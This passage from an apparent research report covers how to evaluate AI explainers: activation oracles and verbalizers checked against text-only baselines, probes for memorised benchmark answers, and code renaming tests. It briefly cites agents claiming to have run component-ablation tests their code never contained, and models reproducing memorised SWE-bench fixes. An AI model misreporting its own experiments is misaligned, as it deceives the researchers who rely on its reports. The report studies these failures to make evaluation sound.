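| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The results behind these averages vary by model and task. With Llama 3, the tuned verbalizer beat the text-only model on athletes' sports, 0.84 to 0.76, but lost on dishes, 0.45 to 0.58, though that task had only 36 examples. With Ministral, it lost on athletes' sports, 0.78 to 0.83. Patchscopes did badly even though Li and colleagues inserted each activation into every layer of the verbalizer in turn and accepted a correct answer from any of them. Its average for Llama 3 also moved from 0.38 to 0.49 when they ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel, so an evaluator should repeat runs before giving much weight to a difference of that size.

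The text-only model ties with the tuned verbalizer because it has the same text and weights that the target model uses to compute its activations. It can therefore work out whatever the target could. Denamganaï proves that if the text settles a question, the activation contains no more information about the answer than the text does, and a description of the activation contains no more than the activation. On such questions, even an excellent verbalizer cannot outperform a perfect reader of the text. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that their six tasks can test whether the activations have lost information about the input, but not whether the target has added anything.

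### Text inversion

The text-only control shows that a verbalizer can pass this benchmark without activations, but not how it uses activations when it has them. Li and colleagues suspected that verbalizers recover the input text from the activations and answer from that text, a shortcut called text inversion. They tested whether this was feasible by splitting the process into two steps.

They first trained a separate model, the inverter, on 8.8 million passages from web pages to reconstruct text from activations. Then they gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary language model that never received the activations. Given the activations for every token, the inverter recovered the input almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts. Answering from the inverter's reconstructions, the language model averaged 0.64 for Llama 3, the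 same as the tuned verbalizer.

Patchscopes uses the activation of a single token, which is much harder to invert. The best inverter had a BLEU score of 13 and turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on these rough reconstructions still averaged 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. When Li and colleagues restricted Patchscopes to one source layer and one insertion point, which is closer to what the inverter had, its average fell to about 0.10.

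This experiment shows that text inversion would be enough to produce the verbalizers' scores on most of the tasks, but not that the verbalizers used it. A verbalizer could also reach the same answers by reading the target's recalled fact directly. To tell which method a verbalizer uses, an evaluator needs questions on which the two methods lead to different answers.

An answer produced by text inversion depends on the activations, but only through the input text, which the evaluator already has. If the claim is about what the target model knows or intends, the answer is no more grounded than a description of the function `binary_search` based only on its name.

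Inversion is enough for someone who only wants to know what text produced an activation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a verbalizer designed to invert. One model reconstructs the text without seeing the question, and a second answers from the reconstruction alone. The user can read the reconstruction to check whether it supports the answer. On questions about the gist and details of short texts, using Llama 3 activations, the system scored 0.61, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.48 for a LatentQA verbalizer. Because a method that can use only recovered text beat two that could use more, questions of this type are a poor test of whether a verbalizer reads anything in the activation beyond the text.

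Activation oracles have a particular reason to invert text, because most of their training rewards something close to it. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples:

- 600,000 asked the oracle to predict up to 50 tokens just before or just after the ones that the activations came from.
- 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text was positive in tone.
- 64,000 were questions about a target model's hidden instructions.

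Predicting the preceding tokens is text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that the oracle can use this shortcut to answer many of the yes-or-no questions when it gets activations for the whole text, so they supplied only one activation in two thirds of those examples.

In their summary of the work, they also warn of a subtler problem. A target model might have noticed several things about a user without ever concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle that reads those clues from the target's activations could draw the conclusion itself and report it as the target's belief. The claim would then be based on the activations but still not be a report of what the target concluded.

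### Activation oracles with the activations removed

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, ran released oracles on tasks a safety researcher might care about. In the largest task, the target model Qwen3-32B worked through arithmetic problems in writing and sometimes stopped to reconsider, writing something like "Wait, but let me verify the last step again." They collected 2,300 of these moments, choosing ones where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. They then gave the oracle activations from a few tokens around each moment and asked it what the model was unsure about.

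About 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. The researchers then gave the preceding text to an ordinary language model and threw out every case it could answer correctly, which left about 100 cases, or roughly 5%.

That 5% is only a rough guide to how often the oracle read something beyond the text, because the filter keeps lucky guesses and discards cases in which the oracle used the target's internal state but the text would have been enough. The filter does show that more than half of the apparent successes were not evidence that the oracle did more than read the text.

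A text-only baseline's score depends heavily on how much text the model gets. When Jakkli and colleagues gave a language model only the few tokens the activations came from, it answered none of 181 cases correctly. When they added the user's original prompt, it answered 51 correctly. An evaluator who ran only the first version would have concluded that text was useless for this task.

They also turned the task into a four-option multiple-choice test, on which the oracle scored 66% and a text-only model 47%. The gap is only about three answers, because the test had 15 questions. The text-only model saw only a punctuation mark and the word "Wait", yet it scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. That could be luck with so few questions, but the wrong options may also have been easy to rule out, which is the weakness that Denamganaï's shuffled evidence measures.

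The oracle clearly beat a text-only reader in one test. Jakkli and colleagues nudged a target model's activations very slightly towards the concept of a pirate. The target's written reply hardly changed, and a language model that read the reply did not detect the change, but the oracle described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". This is the pattern to look for, because the information was in the activations and not in the text.

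In another experiment, Jakkli and colleagues removed the activations and kept the oracle. Qwen3 models contain knowledge of topics that the Chinese government censors, but they often refuse to discuss these topics or lie about them. The researchers hoped an oracle could reveal what the target was withholding. They counted how often it detected censorship on three topics, with three trials each.

| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen with the text |
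|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen Square | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Nine trials are too few to show that the activations made the oracle worse, but nothing here suggests that they helped. The oracle began as a copy of Qwen3, so it already knew the censored facts, and its extra training seems to have weakened its reluctance to mention them. An evaluator who saw only the first column might have mistaken these answers for the target's suppressed thoughts. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running every future oracle without activations as a standard check.

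### Questions that the text does not answer

The text-only control is most useful when the answer is hard to infer from the text, so later researchers have tried to write questions of that kind. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) released AObench, a set of eleven tests for oracles. In one, the oracle must predict which answer the target would give if its reasoning were interrupted. In others, it must identify a secret word or a number in a sum, or is tested on whether its answers are specific enough to be wrong. One of the most direct tests gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts, a design covered in the section on changing the target model.

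*Building Better Activation Oracles* also changed how oracles are trained. In the main change, an AI model split a passage of the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be one that the text of the first part didn't answer but the activations plausibly could. The conference abstract calls these requirements "targetedness" and "solvability". Solvability matters because an oracle trained on unanswerable questions learns to make things up.

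The new questions raised the chance-adjusted AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310. Three further changes raised it to 0.435: text generated by the target instead of web pages, activations from five layers instead of one, and a stronger injected signal. The improved oracles were more specific and invented fewer details, but Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal.

Even these gains may not come from reading activations better. In a footnote, Bauer and colleagues describe training a text-only version of the oracle on the same questions, with the target's text in place of its activations. It performed similarly. They ran this comparison once, early in the project, and say they are too unsure of it to offer it as strong evidence. Still, it is the fairest control in this literature, because it gives both models the same training. If the result held up, an oracle would still be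 useful for checking whether a *particular* activation contains some piece of information, but someone monitoring a model could do as well by training another model to read its text.

An alternative is to ask a question about the target's processing that the text doesn't settle. Denamganaï asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the target's answer to a multiple-choice question, and checked by running the target again without the hint. A simple classifier could find this information in the activations, but judges who read descriptions from an autoencoder or an oracle recovered little of it. The low margin is informative here because the classifier's success shows that the activations contained the information. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that AI agents using activation-based tools to predict behaviour similarly failed to beat a transcript-only baseline. A section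 below covers that kind of test.

### How the baseline can mislead

Most mistakes make the baseline too low, which makes the explainer look better than it is. Li and colleagues, for example, limited replies to 20 tokens. Chat models tend to be wordy, so a text-only model may still be introducing its answer when the limit cuts it off, whereas verbalizers trained on short answers give theirs immediately. In the stereotyped version of Li and colleagues' invented-people test, a Ministral verbalizer named the right country every time, while the text-only model managed 3%. This gap is weaker evidence of reading activations than it looks, because most of the text-only model's replies were refusals or chat that ran past the limit, and the verbalizer scored only 1% on the shuffled version.

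Both methods also need the same number of attempts. On the shuffled data with Llama 3, Patchscopes scored 0.24 on people's favourite sports and 0.27 on their favourite board games, while a single text-only answer scored 0.03 and 0. When Li and colleagues gave the text-only model one attempt for each layer that Patchscopes used, it scored 0.19 on both, since popular sports and games are easy to guess in dozens of attempts.

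A control that uses a different prompt or a weaker model has the same problem. Li and colleagues found that harmless rewording could cut a score on one task by up to 60%, so the two conditions should use exactly the same wording. They should also use the same model. In the censorship experiment, comparing the oracle only with ordinary Qwen would have mixed up the effect of the activations with the oracle's greater tendency to answer.

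The opposite error is to give the explainer too little to work with. Bauer and colleagues gave an oracle the activation of one token and asked why the target was about to reconsider. It scored 1.26 out of 5, worse than a model that had the full text. With activations from 50 tokens, it scored 2.10 and beat the text model. They also argue that earlier near-chance results on sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, came largely from the scoring. On their version of the task, the original oracle nearly always answered "No" and got 50% right. Yet its relative preference for "Yes" separated sycophantic responses from the others well, with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scoring can't fully explain the earlier results, though, because Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUC, which was only 0.60 with activations from the target's whole response.

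If an explainer scores 95% without the artifact, seeing the artifact can add at most five points. The test can then barely distinguish an explainer that reads the artifact carefully from one that confabulates, and a margin near zero doesn't show which it is. Harder questions would fix this by lowering the baseline.

Building such a set by keeping only the questions that the baseline got wrong introduces a bias. Suppose an explainer has an even chance of answering each question correctly, with or without the artifact. If the evaluator keeps the half that it missed without the artifact, its baseline on those questions is zero by construction. With the artifact, it gets half of them right and appears to have gained 50 points from an artifact it never used. The evaluator should choose the questions with one set of baseline runs and measure the baseline with another. The worked evaluation near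 the end of the report covers how to test whether the remaining margin is larger than chance would produce.

Withholding the artifact can also hide prior knowledge, because an explainer may need to see an artifact to recognize it. An explainer that gets only the question "What does this component do?" can't tell which published analysis to recall. Once it sees a few measurements from a much-studied model, it may recognize the model and fill in the rest from a published analysis. It will then score much higher with the artifact than without it, even though it took little from the artifact except its identity. For any artifact that might be well known, the evaluator has to find out separately what the explainer remembers.

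## Checking whether the explainer already knows the published account

The simplest way to find out what an explainer remembers is to name the artifact, supply no code or measurements, and ask for everything it knows. Haklay and colleagues did this with the model behind an agent that seemed to be rediscovering human experts' findings by experiment. The model could recite one of those findings in detail, but it was much harder to tell whether the agent had used that memory.

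### An agent that explains circuits

A *circuit* is a group of components inside a language model that together carry out one task. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published one of the best-known examples, from GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The task is to complete sentences such as one that first mentions Mary and John going to a store and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

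Wang's group sorted the circuit's 26 attention heads into seven classes. Haklay and colleagues used 18 heads in six groups. Roughly, some heads in the earlier layers detect that "John" appears twice. Heads in later layers use this to steer attention away from John, and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name into the prediction. "Negative name mover" heads make the answer less likely, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident.

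Haklay's agent is Claude Opus 4.1 with four tools. It receives 20 texts from a task and one component to explain. It can:

- look up the position of each token in a text;
- see which earlier tokens an attention head attends to;
- translate a component's output into the words it makes more likely;
- replace a component's output with its output on a different text, and see how the target model's prediction changes.

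The agent can also write its own test sentences. When it studied one name mover head, it replaced "gave a drink to" with "talked to", reversed the order of the names and added a third person.

Haklay and colleagues scored the agent against six published analyses. Two cover indirect objects, in different target models. The other four cover circuits that complete a range of years, finish an acronym, name an object's colour, or recall which object is in which box. A judge model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions. An explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 matched it to the description of the right group.

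For comparison, Claude also served as a one-pass labeller, using a fixed set of results from the same tools. Neither system matched the experts consistently, but both came fairly close. The agent made 6,382 tool calls and did no better overall than the one-pass system.

Perhaps the fixed results already contained most of what Claude needed. Some of the published answers are also easy to match. The year-range circuit has only two descriptions, one for all eight of its attention heads and one for all four of its feed-forward layers, the other main kind of component. Anyone who knows a component's kind can pick the right description. But the same model wrote both sets of explanations, so both systems may also have drawn on the same memory.

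### What Claude could recite

In the recall probe, Claude had the name of the circuit and the sentence about Mary and John, but no experimental results or web access. It had to say which heads belong to the circuit, what each one does and how they work together. Claude named the 2022 paper and identified heads by layer and number. Compared with the list of 18 heads, its answer put 16 in the right group and left out only the two negative name movers. It also wrongly included two heads among those that detect repeated names.

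Luck can't explain this. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and Claude named 17 different ones. A random choice of 17 would include about two of the 18 on the list.

GPT-5, the judge, reproduced less of the published account. It assigned six of the 18 heads to the right role and others to the wrong one, and it misattributed the work to Anthropic.

Haklay and colleagues say that they could easily have missed all this. Claude never said that it recognized the task while analysing the circuit, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. For example, the agent called one name mover head a "human recipient identification" mechanism, although the one-pass system called the same head a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published analysis perfectly, so their scores did not look like the result of recall.

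Claude could also do well without remembering the published account. When the researchers asked about the box-tracking circuit, Claude said in every run that it did not know of such a circuit. It then reasoned about how one would have to work: link each object to its box, store the link, find the box named in the question and retrieve its object. This is broadly what the published analysis found. Claude suggested that retrieval typically happens in layers 8 to 11, whereas the published retrieval heads are in layers 14 to 29. But the judge compared descriptions of what components do, not where they are, so a guess like this could earn credit.

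### Whether the agent used its memory

The noise experiment mentioned in the first section tested whether the agent needed its results. Haklay and colleagues blended each result with a copy whose numbers they had shuffled:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result,

where α runs from 0 (all real) to 1 (all shuffled). They ran both systems on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small at α = 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, three times each. Accuracy fell substantially only above 0.7.

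The fall in score is good evidence that the results mattered. With fully shuffled results, the agent still had the example sentences and the head's layer and number, so it would have kept scoring well if it had simply been reciting that head's published role.

The flat part is harder to interpret because the blend preserves more of the real pattern than the value of α suggests. Suppose a head's real output gives 90% probability to the right name. At α = 0.7, the right name still gets about 0.3 × 90% = 27%, while shuffling gives about 63% to some random word. If the shuffle differs from text to text, the most likely word will be a different random word each time, but the second most likely will always be a name from the sentence. An explainer could notice this with no memory of the circuit, or because it remembered the circuit and was looking for confirmation.

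The fall also doesn't show that memory played no part in the ordinary runs. With clean results, the evidence and the published account mostly agree, so the agent could reach the right explanation from either. Shuffled results contradict the published account, and the agent's instructions were to base its conclusions only on experimental results. It might still rely on memory when the evidence and the published account agree, even if it follows the evidence when they conflict.

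It would be useful to add the same noise to circuits that Claude cannot recite. If accuracy fell at a lower α on those than on circuits it can recite, the difference would suggest how much Claude's memory had helped. The comparison would need several circuits of each kind, since some patterns survive shuffling better than others. Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure based on swapping components, which needs no published answer. A later section covers it.

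### Asking for the published text

Most research on contamination probes concerns fixing bugs rather than explaining code, but the problem is the same. The best-studied benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem consists of an *issue* (a bug report or feature request) and the code at the time. The programmers' fix is public and corresponds to the published account.

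OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-turn version of the recall probe. GPT-5 received each problem with its fix and had 15 turns to get another model to reproduce what it had memorized, adjusting its approach to the replies. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced fixes or exact details of some problems. Gemini reproduced details of one problem, including the line numbers of the change, when given only the problem's ID number.

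The questioner has the answer and may reveal part of it, so OpenAI had a judge model check each strong result for hints. The best evidence of prior knowledge is a detail the question doesn't imply. In one case, the hint mentioned avoiding a database query when a username is missing. GPT-5.2 reproduced a condition that also checked for a missing password, as the real fix does.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, graded recall by its depth. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece, from general to specific, and after each round looked for correct details that the prompt had not yet contained. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the problems, and recalled the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is stronger evidence of recall, because the higher one includes cases in which a model named only the right file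 or function, which a programmer who knew the project could often guess.

Another approach is to show the model the start of a text and ask it to continue. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models the code just before each changed passage. Each model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in between 11.7% and 31.6% of the problems. Some of these matches may be chance, since a fix can be a single predictable line and a problem with several changed passages gives the model several opportunities to match one.

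An exact continuation doesn't prove that the text was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected passages that a language model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, either because near-copies had remained in the data or because the passages followed patterns that were easy to continue, such as counting. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the figure dropped to about 1%.

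This is a serious problem for a court deciding whether a company used a particular text. It matters less to someone evaluating an explainer, because a paraphrase of a published analysis is prior knowledge too. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) studies *semantic duplicates*, which repeat the same content in different words. Analyses of well-known circuits have many such duplicates. GPT-5 mentioned software tutorials that replicate the finding in its answer about indirect objects. An evaluator who searches only for exact wording would miss prior knowledge that came from paraphrases.

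Guessing a hidden name is a more controlled test. In *Speak, Memory* (2023), Chang, Soni and colleagues took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage contained only one name, a character's, which they masked. One of the researchers tried to guess the names from the passages alone and got none right. Always answering "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% on the first Harry Potter book, but about 3% on bestsellers overall.

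The probe works only if the name is hard to guess. *ANIMASK* (2026) describes screening stories with five memory probes, including this one, and having people check every alarm. None of the alarms came from real memory. Some came from common names and others from scene headings that scripts repeat. For circuits, an evaluator could mask a head's number in a sentence from the published analysis, since the number is unrelated to the head's role and hard to infer from context.

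### Comparing old artifacts with new ones

If a model does well on old artifacts and worse on similar new ones, memory may explain the difference. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's answers also appeared in the real functions, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects.

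New problems may differ from old ones in difficulty or style as well as familiarity. Most of these newer issues came after the benchmark, but not necessarily after every model's training, so some may have leaked too.

Chen and colleagues used a stronger design, making the same kinds of changes to old and new problems and comparing the effects. They renamed files and functions, reordered definitions, rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did, and reworded the issues. On the older problems, from SWE-bench Verified, these changes lowered success rates by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On issues created after the models' release, success rates stayed about the same, although the agents needed more steps. If the changes had simply made the problems harder, success rates should have fallen on the new issues too, so the models were apparently getting some help from familiarity with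 the old projects.

For explanations of circuits, a new artifact is an analysis that was published after the explainer's training ended or that nobody has published. Few of these exist, and each stops being new when the next generation of models is trained.

### Marker strings and membership inference

Some benchmark designers put a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in every file of a benchmark so that AI developers can find those files and leave them out of training. If a model can reproduce the string, that is evidence that it was trained on text containing it. According to the LessWrong post *Reasons to care about canary strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the string from BIG-bench, a large benchmark released in 2022.

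This shows that their training data contained the string, but not that it contained the test questions. People also put the string in blog posts and discussions about AI evaluation. The post reports that Google filters out the text of benchmark questions rather than every page with a canary string, so Gemini could have learned the string from pages with no questions on them. A model can also learn the questions without the string, if someone copies only the questions. Canary strings can't help with analyses published without one.

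*Membership inference* is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. A typical method checks whether the model assigns the text a higher probability than comparable texts. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several methods on models whose training data was public, and found that most barely beat random guessing. They traced apparent successes to other differences between the training texts and the comparison texts. For example, if the training texts are older, a method can appear to detect training data when it is detecting the age of the writing.

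Later results are only slightly more encouraging. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the methods work when they combine evidence from many documents. That could help with a whole benchmark, but not with a single paper about a circuit. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe the methods that need less compute as brittle. The stronger methods require training many extra models for comparison, which few people evaluating an explainer could do. Asking the explainer directly takes less compute and tells them more.

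### Finding the faulty file without the code

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could find a bug without seeing the program. They gave each model the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

Some issues include the line of code that imports the faulty module, which nearly gives away the file's name. The researchers therefore also reported results that exclude issues containing file paths or import statements. On the remaining issues, o3 scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified, 50% on newer issues from the same projects and 47% on issues from other popular Python projects.

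The 47% suggests how well a model can do from general familiarity with a well-known project. The extra 20 points or so on SWE-bench Verified are better evidence of memory for particular problems, but they are only suggestive, since the sets of issues may differ in difficulty.

A model can also find the correct file by matching words in the issue to file names. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a model to rank a project's files. One saw the file names and the first 50 lines of each file, and the other saw only the names. The two versions ranked a correct file first 57.0% and 55.7% of the time. When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless codes, the scores fell to 39.7% and 0.3%. The first version could use the code in the files, but its score with the real names barely showed this.

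### Web search and contaminated judges

An explainer with web access can look up a published account it doesn't remember. Haklay and colleagues used Claude without search and note that any system with search would need extra checks. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. Search results may reveal the benchmark's name or the question's ID, a page may supply context that narrows down the answer, or a page may contain the answer.

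This taxonomy applies to each step of a search, so an evaluator can use the agent's log to find where a leak occurred. For instance, searching for "GPT-2 layer 9 head 9" could lead to the published role of that head. The explanation would then come from the paper rather than the target model, though a user who only wants the right answer may welcome this. The evaluator can run the agent with and without search to see how much difference it makes.

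A judge model's memory can also distort the scores. GPT-5 remembered part of the indirect-object circuit, and the agent's explanations sometimes began with the layer and number of the head. A judge could recall what that head does and choose the matching description even if the explanation was poor. Haklay and colleagues don't report that this happened, but an evaluator can easily check by giving the judge only the head's layer and number and seeing whether it picks the right description more often than chance. Removing the layer and number from explanations before grading would prevent the problem.

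The risk is greater when the judge has no answer key, because it may compare the explanation with what it learned in training and mark down a correct finding that contradicts a published mistake. Using a judge from a different company than the explainer doesn't solve this, since both models may have learned from the same paper.

### From knowing the answer to using it

A successful recall probe shows that an explainer could have used a published account, but not that it did. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes bug-fixing agents that had memorized a fix but looked for the bug in the wrong place, so they didn't apply the fix where it belonged. An explainer may likewise know an analysis without connecting it to the artifact it is explaining.

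Memory is easiest to detect when the expected answer can't be worked out from the artifact. OpenAI examined a problem whose hidden tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 remembered that the project had added a setting with this name in about the right version, and its written reasoning showed it using that memory as it worked on the problem.

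Mistakes in published accounts can serve the same purpose. One example is the doubtful label "previous-token head" for a head in Pythia-160M. An explainer that confidently repeats this label when its own measurements contradict it has probably taken it from the literature. Haklay's agent did not consistently find the published pattern in this head, which suggests it was using its experimental results in this case.

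An agent's description of its experiments is weaker evidence than its code and tool results, so an evaluator should read those as well. Tan (2025) reports in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that AI agents sometimes claim to have disabled a component to test its role when their code contains no such test. In one case, an agent's "validation" of a circuit only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had started with.

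Comparing an explainer's scores on artifacts it can and cannot recite also doesn't establish whether its explanations come from prior knowledge. Chang and colleagues found that models were better at tasks such as estimating a book's publication date if they had memorized the book. But memorized books also tend to be popular, and models will have read more about them. Similarly, researchers may have chosen well-known circuits because they were unusually clear, so an explainer with no memory of them might also find them easier to explain.

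An explainer that fails to recall the published account may still draw on prior knowledge. Claude denied knowing the box-tracking circuit but still guessed its general design. A model may also fail to recall something under one prompt and produce it under another, which is why OpenAI allowed 15 attempts per problem. It may also recognize an artifact only when it sees the measurements.

A finding of no contamination also goes out of date as new models are released. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, partly because its probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro. It later reported that the best models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that increase may be real progress, but the earlier probes can't show how much because they tested earlier models.

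Recall probes are therefore best for deciding which artifacts need closer testing. If an explainer can recite the published account, the evaluator can alter the artifact so that the account no longer fits, then check whether the explanation matches the altered artifact or the published account.

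## Changing a program and seeing whether the explanation changes

An evaluator can change how a program looks without changing what it does, usually by renaming things. An explanation that comes from the program's logic should then stay the same. The evaluator can also change what the program does while keeping its appearance almost the same, as Khatib and colleagues did by altering one index in `get_min`. The explanation should then change to match the new behavior.

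Each test catches a kind of explainer that can pass the other. The second catches one that recites the textbook account of every program it recognizes, and the first catches one that treats every edit as important.

### A search routine with one comparison reversed

This is the textbook binary search, written in Python:

```python
def binary_search(items, target):
    low, high = 0, len(items) - 1
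    while low <= high:
        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if items[mid] == target:
            return mid
        if items[mid] < target:
            low = mid + 1
        else:
            high = mid - 1
    return -1
```

The program returns the position of `target` in a list sorted from smallest to largest, or -1 if the value isn't there. Changing `items[mid] < target` to `items[mid] > target` makes it work on lists sorted from largest to smallest instead. In the list [1, 3, 5, 7, 9], the original finds all five numbers, while the edited version finds only the 5, because that is the first number it checks. In [9, 7, 5, 3, 1], the edited version finds all five and the original finds only the 5.

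| Version | Explanation from the logic | Explanation from the names |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Finds a value's position in an ascending list | The same |
| All names replaced with single letters | Unchanged | Vague, or a line-by-line description |
| Function renamed `count_matches`, and `mid` renamed `count` | Unchanged | Counts how often a value occurs |
| Original names, `<` changed to `>` | Finds a value's position in a descending list | Finds a value's position in an ascending list |

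The original version can't show whether an explanation comes from the program or from prior knowledge. Replacing the names with single letters can, but an explainer might give a vague answer for many reasons. With the last two edits, an explainer relying on prior knowledge should give a particular wrong answer that it would be unlikely to give for any other reason.

Only the version with the reversed comparison tests whether the explainer read the comparison. An explainer could recognize a binary search from its two limits and midpoint, and describe the first three versions correctly without checking which way the comparison goes. The evaluator also needs a question whose correct answer changes when the comparison is reversed. "It searches a sorted list by repeated halving" is true whichever way the comparison goes, so an evaluator might ask which lists the function works on.

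### What removing the names shows

As the first section described, Le and colleagues found in October 2025 that models' summaries of realistic classes got worse without the original names. They also asked models to predict a program's output on a given input, which names can't affect. Accuracy still fell without the original names, from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval, the collection of realistic classes, and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest solutions.

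They then compared four ways of renaming on the more complex programs (37 classes and 96 contest solutions). The table averages their results for GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 90% |
| Placeholders, such as `var1` | 81% | 83% |
| Strings that look alike | 76% | 76% |
| Terms from another field, such as medicine | 83% | 81% |
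| Misleading, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds | 81% | 87% |

Misleading names reduced performance less than one might expect, and look-alike strings reduced it the most. Nearly identical variable names are easy to confuse, so the drop from look-alike strings may reflect trouble keeping track of the variables rather than reliance on names. To predict an output, a model has to step through the code whatever the function is called, but it can write a summary from the name alone. Misleading names may therefore affect explanations more than output predictions.

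Le and colleagues found one way that names do affect output prediction. They wrote new inputs for the benchmark programs and looked for cases where a model gave the answer for the old input instead. Llama 4 Maverick did this on nine contest programs with their original names, five with look-alike names and three with misleading ones. Familiar names apparently helped it recall published answers.

Results for later models are mixed. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) replaced names in programs with random strings, such as `eAJMfVcq` for `arr`. An updated version of the paper covers two models from late 2025. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.2's score rose from 97.1% to 98.5%, while Gemini 3's fell from 100% to 68.1%. Both models came out after the benchmark, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that the models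 may have been trained on it. Gemini 3's drop is consistent with it having memorized the programs under their original names, but they did not test this.

Their figures for other edits are harder to trust. When they rewrote loops so that the last one or two iterations ran after the loop, GPT-5.2 scored 29.0% and Gemini 3 scored 29.6%. These scores may be so low and so close together because only about 30% of the programs had a suitable loop and the rest counted as failures. The renaming scores may be too high, because each program had up to two renamed versions and seems to have counted as solved if the model got either one right.

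Renaming doesn't remove every clue. The names of library functions usually have to stay, so a method that calls `canRead` on a file still reveals a good deal. In November 2026, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues reported in *More Context, Mixed Results* how well three language models could restore the original names in Java code. The best overall rate of exact recovery was 16.42%, but some wrong guesses were close, such as `getResource` for `getURL`.

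### The objection that names are fair evidence

Names and comments are part of the program, so penalizing an explainer for using them seems odd. A name like `MinesweeperGame` may be the only record of what a class is for. Misleading names can fool human programmers at first too.

Whether names are good evidence depends on the claim. A class's name is good evidence of its purpose, such as running a game of Minesweeper, but a claim about behaviour, such as that a method returns the smallest element, should be checked against the code. If a snippet calls `validate(order)` without defining `validate`, the name is the only evidence of what the function does, so an explainer has to guess and should say so. An evaluator should therefore test claims that can be decided from the supplied code.

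The objection is strongest against tests that remove names, because they take away evidence the explainer was entitled to use. A lower score shows that the names were useful, but not that the explainer neglected the code. A single-letter name isn't misleading, so the edited program isn't a counterfactual artifact by the first section's definition.

Code with a misleading name or an altered comparison still contains everything needed to answer a question about its behaviour, so a careful reader would get it right, while one who trusts the names will make a predictable mistake. Ten explanations of a search routine could become vaguer for many reasons after its names are removed. But if the routine is renamed to suggest that it counts matches, and all ten explanations start to say that it does, that claim almost certainly came from the new name.

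### Names that point the wrong way

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, designed their experiment so that relying on names would cause predictable mistakes. They replaced the names in each program with names from an unrelated "donor" program, matched by type and order of appearance. A model that relies on names should then write a summary that resembles a description of the donor, while a model that is merely confused by the renaming should write a summary that is worse in no particular direction. They often found a shift toward the donor, and neither changing the prompts nor training the models further eliminated it.

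Shen and colleagues also asked for a variable's type in cases where nearby code was enough to determine it without the names, and found that renaming mattered less. The four large models they tested all date from 2024, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for predicting how newer models behave.

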